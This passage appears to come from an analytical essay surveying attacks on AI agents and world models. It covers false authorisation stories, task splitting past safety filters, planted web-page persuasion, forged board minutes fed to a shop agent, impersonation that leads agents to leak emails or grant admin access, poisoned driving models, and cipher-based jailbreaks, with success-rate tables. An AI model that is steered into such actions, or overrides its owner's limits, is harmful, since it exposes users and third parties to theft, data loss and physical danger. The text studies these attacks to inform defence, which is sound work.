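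On this account, a language model reduces all these layers to similarities between texts. Raghavan and Schneier blame training choices for its overconfidence and tendency to please, and deficient engineering for its lack of an interruption reflex. A chatbot asked whether a fast-food worker should give a customer all the money will answer no, but a model at a real drive-through also lacks the basic information to determine whether it is deployed there or being tested on a hypothetical scenario. Developers do test models in staged situations, so this uncertainty is reasonable, but an adversary can exploit it by claiming that nothing is real.

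One reply is that people fall for false stories too. Raghavan and Schneier themselves give two examples. In the "big store" cons of the Depression, teams of swindlers created entire fake businesses to draw in victims. In the 1990s and 2000s, a man phoned fast-food restaurants, claimed to be a police officer, and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees.

These victims all had rich world models, but they were deceived for different reasons. The visitor to the fake business lacked evidence of the deception, because the swindlers had staged everything there was to see. The restaurant manager had evidence that something was wrong, because police officers do not ask restaurant managers to conduct searches for them over the phone. But the manager failed to understand that evidence and did not act on it. A better world model mainly helps with such failures of understanding.

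A small calculation shows why. Suppose 1,000 people ask a security assistant to probe a company's network for weaknesses, and all of them say that the company has hired them. This is true of 980 of them, and the other 20 are criminals. By Bayes' rule, the odds that somebody with this story is a criminal are

P(criminal | story) / P(genuine | story) = (20 / 980) × P(story | criminal) / P(story | genuine).

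If the criminals copy the genuine testers' wording, the last fraction is 1 and the odds remain 20 to 980, however much the assistant understands about hacking. Understanding helps only if it reveals a sign that the criminals failed to copy or a check that they cannot pass. Otherwise the assistant can only weigh the benefit of helping testers against the harm of helping criminals. If each genuine test gains 1 point and each break-in loses c points, helping everyone scores higher than refusing everyone as long as c is below 49. An assistant could therefore reason perfectly, choose the best policy available on its evidence and still help 20 criminals.

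### A test that the model sets and marks itself

In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) tested how five models responded to a user who claimed, without supplying credentials, to have helped develop them. All five rejected the claim. The user then asked each model to write questions that would distinguish a developer from an ordinary user, and to judge the answers. The researchers had prepared the answers from public documentation and general engineering knowledge.

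Claude refused to set the test because it could not check the answers. ChatGPT asked questions but concluded that the answers could show what the user knew but not who the user was. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2 set and marked the test, then accepted the user as a developer. Mistral asked about things like an undisclosed dataset, although it had no record to check the answers against.

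None of the models had any evidence for the claim, so better evidence cannot explain the difference. Three of them correctly said they could not verify the claim, then treated their own quiz as verification. This is similar to ChatGPT explaining how a queen moves and then breaking the rule. The study reports one outcome per model, so it does not show how often this happens.

The mistake seems to have done little damage. Qwen and Mistral said that the user's new status gave no extra access, though this is only their own account of what they would do. In a more practical test, the user asked Llama for server names and secret keys, and it still refused.

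### Spies who posed as security testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which attacked roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful. Claude was trained to refuse such work, so the operators claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing.

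Their software also divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in and deciding which data to take.

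Claude often had too little evidence to tell that the story was false. Companies do hire testers to attack their networks, and a copy of Claude that is asked to scan one server sees the same thing whether the client is real or not. Other jobs contained clues. In one database theft, Claude logged in with stolen credentials, created an account for later access, downloaded the results and sorted them by their value as intelligence. A tester needs to show that a thief could reach the data, but has little reason to sort it that way.

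Anthropic's account does not make clear how many of these clues any one copy of Claude saw. Anthropic says that Claude worked without access to the broader malicious context, but also that it kept track of operations across sessions spanning several days. Outsiders don't have the conversations, so they cannot tell how much Claude understood of what it was doing. Anthropic could see more than any single copy could, and the sustained activity eventually exposed the operation.

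Claude's own errors hindered the attackers. It sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

This way of working has since spread. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, found it in every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that high-risk actors now stand out by how they organise the AI's work, and no longer by their technical skill.

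A request may reveal little about its purpose. In one case in the 2026 disclosure, an attacker with suspected links to the extortion group ShinyHunters had broken into two companies and extorted them. The attacker also claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from the same companies through bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws. A request to find a flaw in their software could have been meant for extortion or for a bounty.

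Controlled work suggests that a false story can be enough to exploit a model. *Rouxii* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out penetration tests, found that a stated authorisation combined with step-by-step framing led models to take offensive actions they otherwise refused, without a jailbreak.

### Harmless parts of a harmful task

Task splitting can work even without a false story. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an attacker who cannot carry out a harmful task alone. The attacker has one model break the task into innocent-looking questions, puts each question to a more capable model, and combines the answers. The more capable model has nothing to refuse because each question is harmless.

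In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether agents would carry out harmful tasks that had been split into harmless-looking steps. They used 253 office tasks, such as altering invoices or falsifying audit records. A safety filter readily rejects an instruction to insert a backdated row into an audit log, so the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each task as three to nine steps, six on average, with no step containing both the operation and the detail that made it harmful. Three safety filters, which saw each step without the others, classified about 97% of the steps as benign. Leading agents refused most of the tasks when given them whole, but they refused very few of the steps and often completed the attack.

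The researchers had designed the tasks to divide cleanly, which partly explains the low refusal rate, so the result does not show how many real crimes an attacker could divide this way. It does suggest that the agent's understanding of fraud may be irrelevant, because even an expert on fraud would have no grounds for refusing a step that arrives alone in a new session. If all the steps arrive in one conversation, however, the agent has the evidence and has failed to connect it. A company can look for patterns across a user's requests, but an attacker can spread the steps over several accounts or several companies' models.

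Kothamasu and colleagues also required that each whole task be too hard for a weak model without safety training. Otherwise an attacker could use the weak model and wouldn't need to deceive a stronger one.

### A shopkeeper that believed its customers

In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, where the staff tried hard to take advantage of it. *Project Vend* describes the first month, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop under the name Claudius. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances, but customers talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days, even though it had all the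 evidence it needed to stop.

Part of the shop was staged. Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, and its wholesaler was Andon Labs, which helped run the experiment. At one point Claudius insisted that it was a person and would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know what triggered this, but notes that Claudius had discovered some of the deceptions in its set-up.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a later phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock and could check prices in a web browser. Its instructions made it research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. It also had a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash. Loss-making weeks became rare, and discounts fell by about 80%. The manager probably contributed little to this, since it approved about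 eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it denied. The display of purchase prices gave Claudius evidence it had lacked, and the procedures made it look for more. Because the models also changed, the results do not show how much each improvement contributed.

Claudius became much better at honest business but remained easy to fool. During a vote on the manager's name, an employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this without proof, although it could have asked the supposed voters on Slack, the office chat system. It then announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected chief executive. In another case, Claudius and its manager were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. Both agents knew the terms of the deal but either did not know the law or failed to apply it.

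Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* had more success with forged documents. In a 2025 article republished by To Vima, Joanna Stern recounts that a colleague accused the older version of Claudius of breaking a company rule that he had made up, and Claudius cut all its prices to zero. Another reporter gave the newer version forged minutes of a board meeting in which the board suspended the manager's powers and all for-profit sales. Both agents accepted the minutes, and everything was free again.

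The machine had no sensors, so Claudius depended on people even to know what was in the fridge. It also could not tell from a PDF of board minutes whether the board had met. But the minutes came from a customer and made everything free for customers, which should have made Claudius suspicious. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that its long conversation history had made it harder for Claudius to keep track of its goals. Anthropic also said that this version had fewer guardrails than the public one.

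Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, Claudius may sometimes have doubted a story but gone along with it anyway, and a better world model would not prevent that.

### Persuasion on a web page

A web page can also present a false situation. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. In one test, a user asks for the details of a calendar event. The event's location field contains a notice that the reader must accept terms and conditions before going on, with a link to the attacker's site. The attack succeeds if the agent clicks the link.

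The researchers combined 18 everyday tasks with 35 planted texts, giving 630 trials per model. Each text paired one of seven principles of human persuasion with one of five techniques for manipulating language models.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that got a click |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
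| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

The average success rate was 25%. A click does not show that an attacker could then have stolen anything, and Llama's rate may have been low partly because its general abilities were limited.

Based on the published counts, the agent clicked in 32% of trials when the text claimed that others had already complied, compared with 18% when it appealed to a shared identity. Telling the agent to ignore its instructions worked only 15% of the time, about half as often as giving it a ready-made chain of reasoning. Every text used some form of persuasion, so the benchmark cannot show how much persuasion adds to a plain command.

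Small changes that adapted the story to the user's task, such as replacing "this content" with "the details of the event", raised average success from 3% to 19% on a calendar task and from 7% to 17% on a food-delivery task. The paper calls these its two most vulnerable tasks, which is hard to reconcile with starting rates so far below the overall average.

Real websites ask visitors to accept terms, so an agent has to click on some of these requests to be useful. But real websites don't put the request in an event's location field, and the agents could see where the text was. Korgul and colleagues also gave agents screenshots or the page's full code, and success rates hardly changed. This suggests the agents mostly failed to use evidence they already had.

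### Agents that obeyed strangers

An agent with its own email account may receive such stories from anyone who can write to it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email, chat accounts and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but for two weeks 20 researchers could also talk to the agents and try to make them misbehave. The study was designed to find out what could go wrong, so it reports no failure rates.

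The agents did most of what strangers asked unless a request looked obviously suspicious. One researcher told an agent that time was running out and got a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused to reveal the social security number in an email but then forwarded the whole email with the number in it. These agents had the evidence they needed, since the second could see the number and had just treated it as private. Shapira and colleagues conclude that such agents lack a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom they serve, who else their actions affect and what they owe to each.

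A researcher impersonated an agent's owner and succeeded only where the agent lacked the evidence to detect it. The researcher changed their display name to the owner's. In the channel they had already been using, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID was still the researcher's and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, the agent could not see the earlier conversation and accepted the name. It then deleted its own memory files and gave the impostor administrative access. Shapira and colleagues count this among the structural weaknesses of language models, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data. Yet they also point out that storing the owner's ID in the agent's instructions would partly fix the problem on that platform, and the agent had already used an ID to detect the impostor in the first channel.

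In another attack, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" with special rules. On one holiday, the agent tried to get other agents to shut down. The agent lacked some evidence because it did not see the edits being made, but it never questioned why it should follow a document that a stranger could change.

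Some attacks failed. One agent rejected more than 14 variations on fake system commands and override tags. Another refused a researcher's request to move a file, while a different agent complied with the same request. The two then compared notes, which gave them evidence of a pattern. The agent that had refused pointed out that the researcher was trying the same approach on both, and the other decided to stop complying.

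In the last of these attempts, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that a thief had taken over the owner's email and chat accounts. Both agents refused to believe it. They then asked the supposedly stolen chat account for confirmation and treated its reply as proof, although a thief would have given the same reply. One agent also rejected the sender's offers to prove their identity, sensibly reasoning that the sender would then be deciding what counted as proof. The agents were right about this email, but they would have responded the same way to a real owner who had lost both accounts. Better reasoning would have shown them that they could not tell a false claim from a true one without some other way to reach the owner.

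## When the world model is a separate component that predicts consequences

Before running a command that a stranger has suggested, an agent could ask a separate program what the command would do. Such a program is a world model built as a component of its own. Its input is the record of what the agent has observed and done so far, plus an action that the agent is only considering. Its output is a prediction of what the agent would observe next:

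ôₜ₊₁ = M(o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ).

Here M is the world model, oₜ is the latest observation, aₜ is the proposed action and ôₜ₊₁ is the prediction. For an agent that types commands into a computer, the observation is the text the computer returns. For a self-driving car, it is the next camera image. The agent can try out a long plan without carrying out any of it by adding each prediction to the record, proposing another action and getting a new prediction.

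### LeCun's proposal

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and chairs the start-up AMI Labs, wants to build agents around a component that predicts the consequences of their actions. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that almost none of today's agents can make such predictions, and that acting without them "might be dangerous".

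LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, the slides for that lecture, describes an agent that searches for a good plan. The agent proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the state of the world after each one. A task cost T measures how far the final predicted state is from the goal. A guardrail cost G measures how badly a predicted state breaks a safety rule. The agent looks for the sequence with the lowest total, roughly

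T(ŝₙ) + G(ŝ₁) + … + G(ŝₙ),

where ŝₙ is the predicted state after the last of n actions. For a robot carrying a kettle of boiling water, the task cost would fall as the kettle got closer to the table, and the guardrail cost would rise steeply in any predicted state where the kettle tipped over.

In a February 2025 talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" and contrasted them with LLMs, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. Jailbreaks bypass a chatbot's learned habit of refusing. In LeCun's design, safety rules are part of the calculation that selects the action, so an attacker cannot persuade the agent to ignore them. But the agent applies those rules to predicted states, so an attacker can try to make the predictions wrong.

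### Why planners favour overrated plans

Planning can turn a rare prediction error into a frequent failure, even without an attacker. Suppose a warehouse robot compares 1,000 routes to a shelf. 900 are safe and take at least 60 seconds. The other 100 take 40 seconds because they cut across an aisle where somebody is working. The world model correctly predicts a near miss on 98 of the fast routes but wrongly predicts an empty aisle on the other two. The guardrail rules out the 98, leaving 902 routes. The robot would take a dangerous route about 0.2% of the time if it picked among these at random, but it takes one every time because it picks the fastest.

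A longer search makes this worse. If the model has an independent 2% chance of missing the danger on each shortcut, a planner that considers 10 shortcuts has an 18% chance of finding at least one such error, and a planner that considers 100 has an 87% chance. More search usually helped KataGo, partly because it could work out each new position from the actual rules of Go, whereas a planner that searches a learned model has to rely on the model's predictions.

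*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, finds the same effect in research on robot learning. It notes that a model's confidence may match its accuracy on average and still be far too high for the plans that a planner selects. It also describes an experiment with a simulated cart that balances a pole. Nathan Lambert and others altered the last layer of a world model so that planning with it worked badly, but the model still fit recorded data as well as before, so a developer who checked only that fit would not have noticed the problem.

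An adversary can also target the planner's choice directly. That choice depends mainly on the few imagined futures with the highest scores, so the adversary only needs to change those. Duan, Zhang and Luo (2026), in *TRAP*, designed a small patch for the camera's view that lowers these scores so that the planner picks a worse plan. Computing the patch required full access to the agent's world model, but no tampering with its training. They report that two agents, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, performed significantly worse. The patch may also have disrupted the agents' perception of the present, so the change in ranking may not explain the whole effect.

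### Predicting what a script will do

*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) studies world models that predict the effects of computer commands. It considers an agent that uses the world model to predict what each script will do, and runs the script only if the predicted result looks acceptable. In the opening example, a script is supposed to clear old files out of a project folder. The world model assumes that the machine has a setting that names this folder, as GitHub's build servers do. The real machine lacks this setting, so the script deletes system programs instead.

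The researchers tested two open models, Qwen-AgentWorld (35 billion parameters) and Meta's Code World Model, or CWM (32 billion parameters). A free language model wrote 700 short scripts, 100 for each of seven kinds of difficulty. The researchers ran each script on an isolated machine for up to 30 seconds. They then compared the models' predictions with the script's exit code (a number that shows whether it finished without an error) and the exact text it printed.

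| Difficulty | Qwen, exit code | Qwen, exact output | CWM, exit code | CWM, exact output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading names or structure | 100% | 91% | 90% | 31% |
| Planted instructions | 100% | 96% | 99% | 55% |
| Heavy computation | 72% | 48% | 56% | 31% |
| Chance | 94% | 31% | 92% | 9% |
| Missing knowledge | 95% | 41% | 85% | 9% |
| State of the outside world | 87% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
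| Very long output | 87% | 25% | 26% | 16% |
| All scripts | 91% | 48% | 77% | 23% |

The overall exit-code scores are less impressive than they look, because 612 of the 700 scripts finished cleanly. A program that always predicted success would have been right about 87% of the time, which is better than CWM and nearly as good as Qwen.

Both models were biased towards predicting success. Among the 75 scripts that ran out of time or memory, Qwen predicted the right exit code for 49% and CWM for 1%. Among scripts that ended in an error, the figures were 31% and 8%, though there were only 13 of them. A safety check needs to predict these failures accurately, and a planner that searches for promising actions will tend to find the ones whose failure the model has missed.

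The exact-output scores, in contrast, probably make the models look worse than they are. A prediction counts as wrong if a single character differs, even though a wrong time of day in a log file rarely matters. Wang and colleagues propose a more useful standard, under which an error is critical if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as whether to allow a plan. Imgrund and colleagues did not score the scripts this way, so their figures do not show how often a harmful script would have passed the check.

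Both models underestimated running times in 95% of cases. CWM predicted under one second for 90% of the scripts, and Qwen for 19%, although many of them actually took tens of minutes. These figures seem to cover only the scripts with heavy computation, because 21% of the scripts in this part of the study were still running after an hour, while only 11% of all 700 exceeded the 30-second or memory limit in the main test. An agent that relied on such estimates could start a job that ties up its machine for hours.

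The paper's summary reports an attack success rate of up to 95%, where success means causing a wrong prediction. The study includes no complete attack on a working agent, and Imgrund and colleagues knew of no publicly available agent that relied on such a world model. Of the four conditions for exploiting a gap, they mainly establish that an adversary can discover the errors, since a free language model wrote the scripts from general descriptions of each difficulty.

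### Errors that more training would not remove

Imgrund and colleagues call four of the seven difficulties fundamental:

- Heavy computation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever finish. For some programs, the only way to find out how long they take is to run them.
- Chance. When several processes race to write to the same place, the operating system determines their order at that moment. The world model predicts one order, and an adversary could write a script that does harm only in another.
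- Missing knowledge. Both models predicted that a recently added option of a standard tool would work. They were right about the new version of the tool, but the test machine had an old one.
- The outside world. Both models predicted that a certain network connection was active, but the test machine had no connection of that name.

They consider the other three fixable in principle, because these come from weaknesses in current language models. For example, Qwen had to predict the output of a script that printed one word a million times. It wrote the word 18,380 times and never reached the exit code.

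"Fundamental" is too strong for some of these errors. No amount of training lets a model deduce which version of a tool is on a particular machine, but an agent can look that up and add it to the model's input. Like the agent that could not see a stranger's account ID, the world model lacks evidence that somebody can supply. Turing's proof rules out a predictor that is right about every program, but it allows one that is right about most and answers "unknown" for the rest. A guardrail that treated "unknown" as unsafe would protect the machine but would also block some harmless scripts.

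Random outcomes are harder to deal with. Generating several predictions can show that a result varies, but may miss a rare outcome that an adversary has prepared. Even a trial run on an identical machine could miss it.

### A world model that ignores planted instructions

Although Qwen-AgentWorld is itself a language model, it almost never obeyed instructions planted in a script. It predicted the correct exit code for all 100 of these scripts and the exact output for 96. It did nearly as well on misleading code, such as a function that looks like a familiar algorithm but contains a small change. In one script, a comment told the reader to print "error" whatever the result of the calculation. Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted that the script would print 53, whereas CWM predicted "error".

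Imgrund and colleagues suggest that training explains this resistance. A chatbot learns to follow instructions, but a world model learns to predict what happens, and comments don't affect what a program does. If so, the resistance came from an accurate model of what the text would do rather than from a list of known attacks. This is evidence against the view that any language model that reads trusted and untrusted text in one stream must be easy to attack with prompt injection.

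This evidence is limited because the researchers did not tune the scripts against Qwen, and the Go programs that withstood old attacks often lost to new ones. CWM's score of 55% is also hard to interpret. Its output predictions were even less accurate in every other category, so many of its errors here may have been ordinary mistakes, and its prompt was written for Qwen.

Still, the result suggests an advantage of a separate world model. Suppose a planted command leads an agent to try to upload a file of passwords. If the world model is not fooled by the same text, it can predict that the passwords will leave the machine, and a guardrail can stop the upload. But the guardrail would also block an upload the user wanted, unless the system had another way to tell who had asked for it.

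A separate world model adds a new risk of leaking secrets. Its record of past actions may contain a password that the agent has since deleted from the machine, and an adversary might recover the password from the model's predictions.

### Attacks on driving and robot models

An adversary who can tamper with training data may be able to choose which error a world model makes. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) demonstrated this on an open driving system. The system's world model takes four video frames as input and predicts the next four, and a second component uses the world model's internal representation to choose the car's path. In some training clips, the researchers edited an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames but not the next four, so the model could learn that such riders disappear.

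The researchers altered 5% of the training clips this way. When the rider appeared in all four frames of a test clip, the poisoned model left him out of its entire forecast in 92.5% of cases, compared with 18.8% for a model trained on clean clips. In 86.2% of cases, the model left him out and the system chose a path without braking or giving way, compared with 12.5% for the clean system. The researchers had not altered the examples used to train the second component to drive. The poisoned system did no worse than the clean one on ordinary clips, so routine testing would not have exposed the attack.

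The error was fairly specific. A rider in blue clothes triggered the full failure in 24.6% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%. Shuai and colleagues measured planned paths on recorded video rather than driving a car, so the figures are not collision rates. The attack also requires the adversary to get clips into the training data, although developers of driving systems often use outside recordings and models.

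Altered camera images can harm a robot's world model without any access to its training. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four agents on 20 simulated tasks, using full knowledge of each agent's internal workings. They scored performance from 0 to 1, averaged over alterations of increasing size. With random noise, the agents averaged 0.84 on robot-arm tasks and 0.75 on tasks such as balancing and walking. One attack used alterations calculated to make the state inferred from the camera clash with the state the world model had predicted, and it reduced the averages to 0.56 and 0.38. It was the most damaging of the attacks tested in only 4 of the 80 combinations of agent and task.

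On four of the tasks, the same attack did more damage in the first half of an episode (average score 0.73) than in the second (0.80). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to early errors that stay in the agent's memory. When they altered only every fourth image, the average was 0.94, about the same as with random noise. Frequent correct observations apparently let the agents recover, which an agent cannot do while it is imagining a long plan. These attacks made the robots fail at their tasks but did not make them take specific actions chosen by the attacker.

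In some systems, the predictions can fail to match the actions. Wang and colleagues describe an attack on models that produce a predicted future and an action together. The attack changed the actions enough to make simulated tasks fail but hardly changed the predicted futures, so a guardrail that checked only those futures would have detected little wrong. LeCun's design should be less exposed to this problem because it predicts the consequences of the particular action it is considering. In another experiment in the survey, corrupting one robot system's predicted futures had little effect on its performance. An adversary gains little from corrupting predictions that a system hardly uses, but guardrails on such predictions would not offer much protection either.

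### What "safe by design" depends on

LeCun could object that these experiments tested the wrong kind of world model. He argues that a world model should predict an abstract summary of the next state, leaving out irrelevant or unpredictable details, instead of generating text or video. This would help with some of the errors in *False Prophets*. The model could predict "the script prints a word a million times" without writing out the words, and it would not have to predict the time of day in a log. But an abstract prediction is just as wrong as a detailed one if it is based on the wrong version of a tool or fails to account for a missing setting.

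Predicting in an abstract form does not prevent attacks either. The four robot agents that Zhang and colleagues attacked also predict in a compressed internal form. The survey describes an attack by Ethan Rathbun and others on DINO-WM, a model that LeCun's slides present as an example of robot planning. Rathbun's team trained a separate controller on situations predicted by DINO-WM and altered the images from which those predictions began. The controller learned to misbehave when it later encountered a trigger. The controller ran only in simulation and had no guardrails, so this was not a test of LeCun's full design.

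Gaps can also arise when a summary that is good enough for the task omits details a guardrail needs, such as how hard a robot's hand is pressing on someone's arm. Even a perfect prediction doesn't help if nobody has written the relevant rule. For example, a guardrail against collisions does not forbid spilling boiling water.

LeCun's claim is therefore partly right. A guardrail inside the planner is harder to bypass by argument than a habit of refusing, and its designers can state what it forbids. But it applies to predicted outcomes, so it protects people only as far as the world model predicts the relevant harm correctly. Even if the poisoned driving model had been given a strict rule against hitting riders, its planned path would have satisfied the rule because the forecast contained no rider.

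## When a system is too weak to carry out the attack

The best reason to count inability as protection is that it can stop a harmful plan even when the system doesn't predict the harm, which a guardrail can't do. Adversaries get past filters and safety training by finding new stories, formats and forgeries, but none of these gives a model a skill it lacks. Inability also protects against attacks that nobody has noticed. Chiang and colleagues' web agent, for example, rarely refused harmful requests on real websites but almost never managed to carry them out.

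This protection is strongest against long tasks. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, the agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and one mistake ruins the attack. The agent then finishes 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the attacks it starts. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes about 82%, so a small improvement in reliability can remove most of the protection.

### Steering, finishing and the harm done

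The expected harm from an attack is a product of four factors:

expected harm = R × S × C × H.

R is the chance that the adversary reaches the system, for example because an agent opens the page containing the planted text. S is steerability, C is completion, and H is the harm a completed attack does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that adversaries who reach a weak agent can steer it 80% of the time, and it completes 10% of the attacks it takes up, so 8% of attacks succeed. Its successor can be steered only 20% of the time but completes 90% of the attacks it takes up, so 18% succeed. The successor would be safer than the weak agent only if adversaries could steer it less than about 8.9% of the time (8 divided by 90). In general, a more capable agent is safer only if steerability falls by a larger factor than completion rises, and here completion rises ninefold.

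That comparison keeps R and H fixed, but both are likely to rise with ability. When an agent finishes its tasks, people trust it with more valuable accounts and give it more work, so it reads more pages that strangers can write on. If a successful attack on the successor did five times as much harm, the break-even steerability would be about 1.8%.

The formula also treats an unfinished attack as harmless, which makes weak systems look safer than they are. If an agent tries to move a company's files to a thief's server and loses half of them on the way, it has not completed the thief's task, but the company no longer has its files.

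### Attacks that weaker models could not read

A model cannot carry out a request that it cannot decode. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, sent GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 harmful requests written in various codes. GPT-3.5 never gave a usable reply in Morse code or in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 gave usable replies 86% of the time in Morse code and 94% in the Caesar cipher. Both models could at least partly decode ASCII, the numbers that computers use for letters. Averaged over 11 kinds of harmful request, GPT-3.5 gave unsafe replies in the ASCII tests 23.7% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 72.1% of the time.

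GPT-3.5 seems to have been safer here only because it was confused. For requests about crime, 37% of its ASCII replies were unsafe, compared with 68% for GPT-4. But only 48% of GPT-3.5's replies made sense at all, so roughly three-quarters of its usable replies were unsafe, which is no better than GPT-4. (This is approximate, because the team checked usability on a smaller sample.)

However, models that could read a code did not always comply with harmful requests written in it. Claude 2 gave usable replies in ASCII 96% of the time, and none of them was unsafe. GPT-4's unsafe replies fell to 6.5% when the prompt no longer included examples of unsafe answers. Mismatched generalisation requires a model that can read the code, but a developer can still extend safety training to cover that skill.

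These attacks relied on codes that appeared in the model's training data. Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, instead made up a new code each time and taught it to the model during the conversation. Replacing more letters of the alphabet made the code harder. Small models decoded the request and refused it when only a few letters were replaced, and produced gibberish when nearly all were. The attack worked best in between, where a model could still follow the code but often failed to refuse.

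An adversary who can adjust the difficulty this way loses little by attacking a weaker model. With up to 20 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 86.3% of 320 harmful requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 82.1% with the weaker Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4o mini was slightly more vulnerable than the stronger GPT-4o, at 64.1% against 59.1%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the attack gets stronger as models improve, but these success rates only weakly support that. Their better evidence is that stronger models kept more of their knowledge while writing in code, which would have made their harmful answers more useful.

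A system's inability to read a request can also help the attacker if that system is supposed to guard against the attack. The team put safety filters around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A filter based on GPT-4o mini lowered the attack's success rate by only 9 percentage points, from 73.8%. One based on Claude 3 Haiku stopped almost every attack, but it also blocked 96% of harmless encoded messages.

### Agents that could not finish

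The best-known evidence that agents fail to finish attacks comes from *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study that tested web agents on copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The attacker could write posts and comments but not alter the rest of the page. In a typical test, the user asked the agent to comment on a post, and the attacker planted instructions to do something else first, such as delete the user's project or change the email address on the account. The agents began to follow the attacker in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the model and set-up, but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%.

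Evtimov and colleagues then labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand. Some hijacked agents went back to the user's task. Others tried to help the attacker, as their written reasoning showed, but clicked on the wrong things. The researchers called this "security through incompetence". OpenAI's o1, a more capable model, was the easiest to divert and the most likely to finish an attack, but it completed only about a fifth of those it began.

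Some of these failures may have had another cause. In half of the trials, the attacker hid the command in the web address of a link. These links diverted Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 81% of trials, but it completed none of the attacks. Plain-text commands diverted it in only 26% of trials, but it completed 7% of these attacks, about a quarter of those it began. The team suggests that Claude, which worked from screenshots, may not have seen the whole address. If so, it failed because it never saw the full command, and a better-designed attack would have got further.

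The agents also succeeded on only 2% to 21% of ordinary tasks from the benchmark that WASP builds on, so few people would pay for an agent whose security depended on being this weak.

How much a system's incompetence protects it also depends on the task. In WASP, Sonnet 3.7 completed about 7% of the attacks it began. In *VPI-Bench* (2025), which hides commands in what an agent sees on the screen, Sonnet 3.7 completed about two-thirds of the attacks it attempted on an imitation of Amazon. The two studies define an attempt differently, but a gap this large suggests that a model has no single completion rate across tasks.

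Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *RedTeamCUA*, tested agents that control a whole computer, placing them directly in front of the planted text. In these tests, an agent's ability to carry out an attack depended heavily on the type of harm. On a copy of a web forum, GPT-4o tried to leak the user's private files in 88% of cases and never succeeded. It tried to delete or corrupt files in 95% of cases and succeeded in 90%. Leaking a file took many steps, while deleting one could take a single command. An adversary can also make the attack easier for the agent by spelling out the commands to run, as half of the planted texts did.

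The researchers later ran 50 of their tasks from the beginning, so that the agent had to find the page with the planted text by itself, and they added newer models. They inspected each run and recorded why the attack failed. From their counts one can work out three of the four factors in the formula:

| Agent | Reached the planted text | Steered, once there | Finished, once steered | Attacks that succeeded |
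|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 35 of 50 | 32 of 35 | 25 of 32 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 39 of 50 | 30 of 39 | 24 of 30 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 of 46 | 39 of 44 | 38 of 39 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 25 of 25 | 50% |

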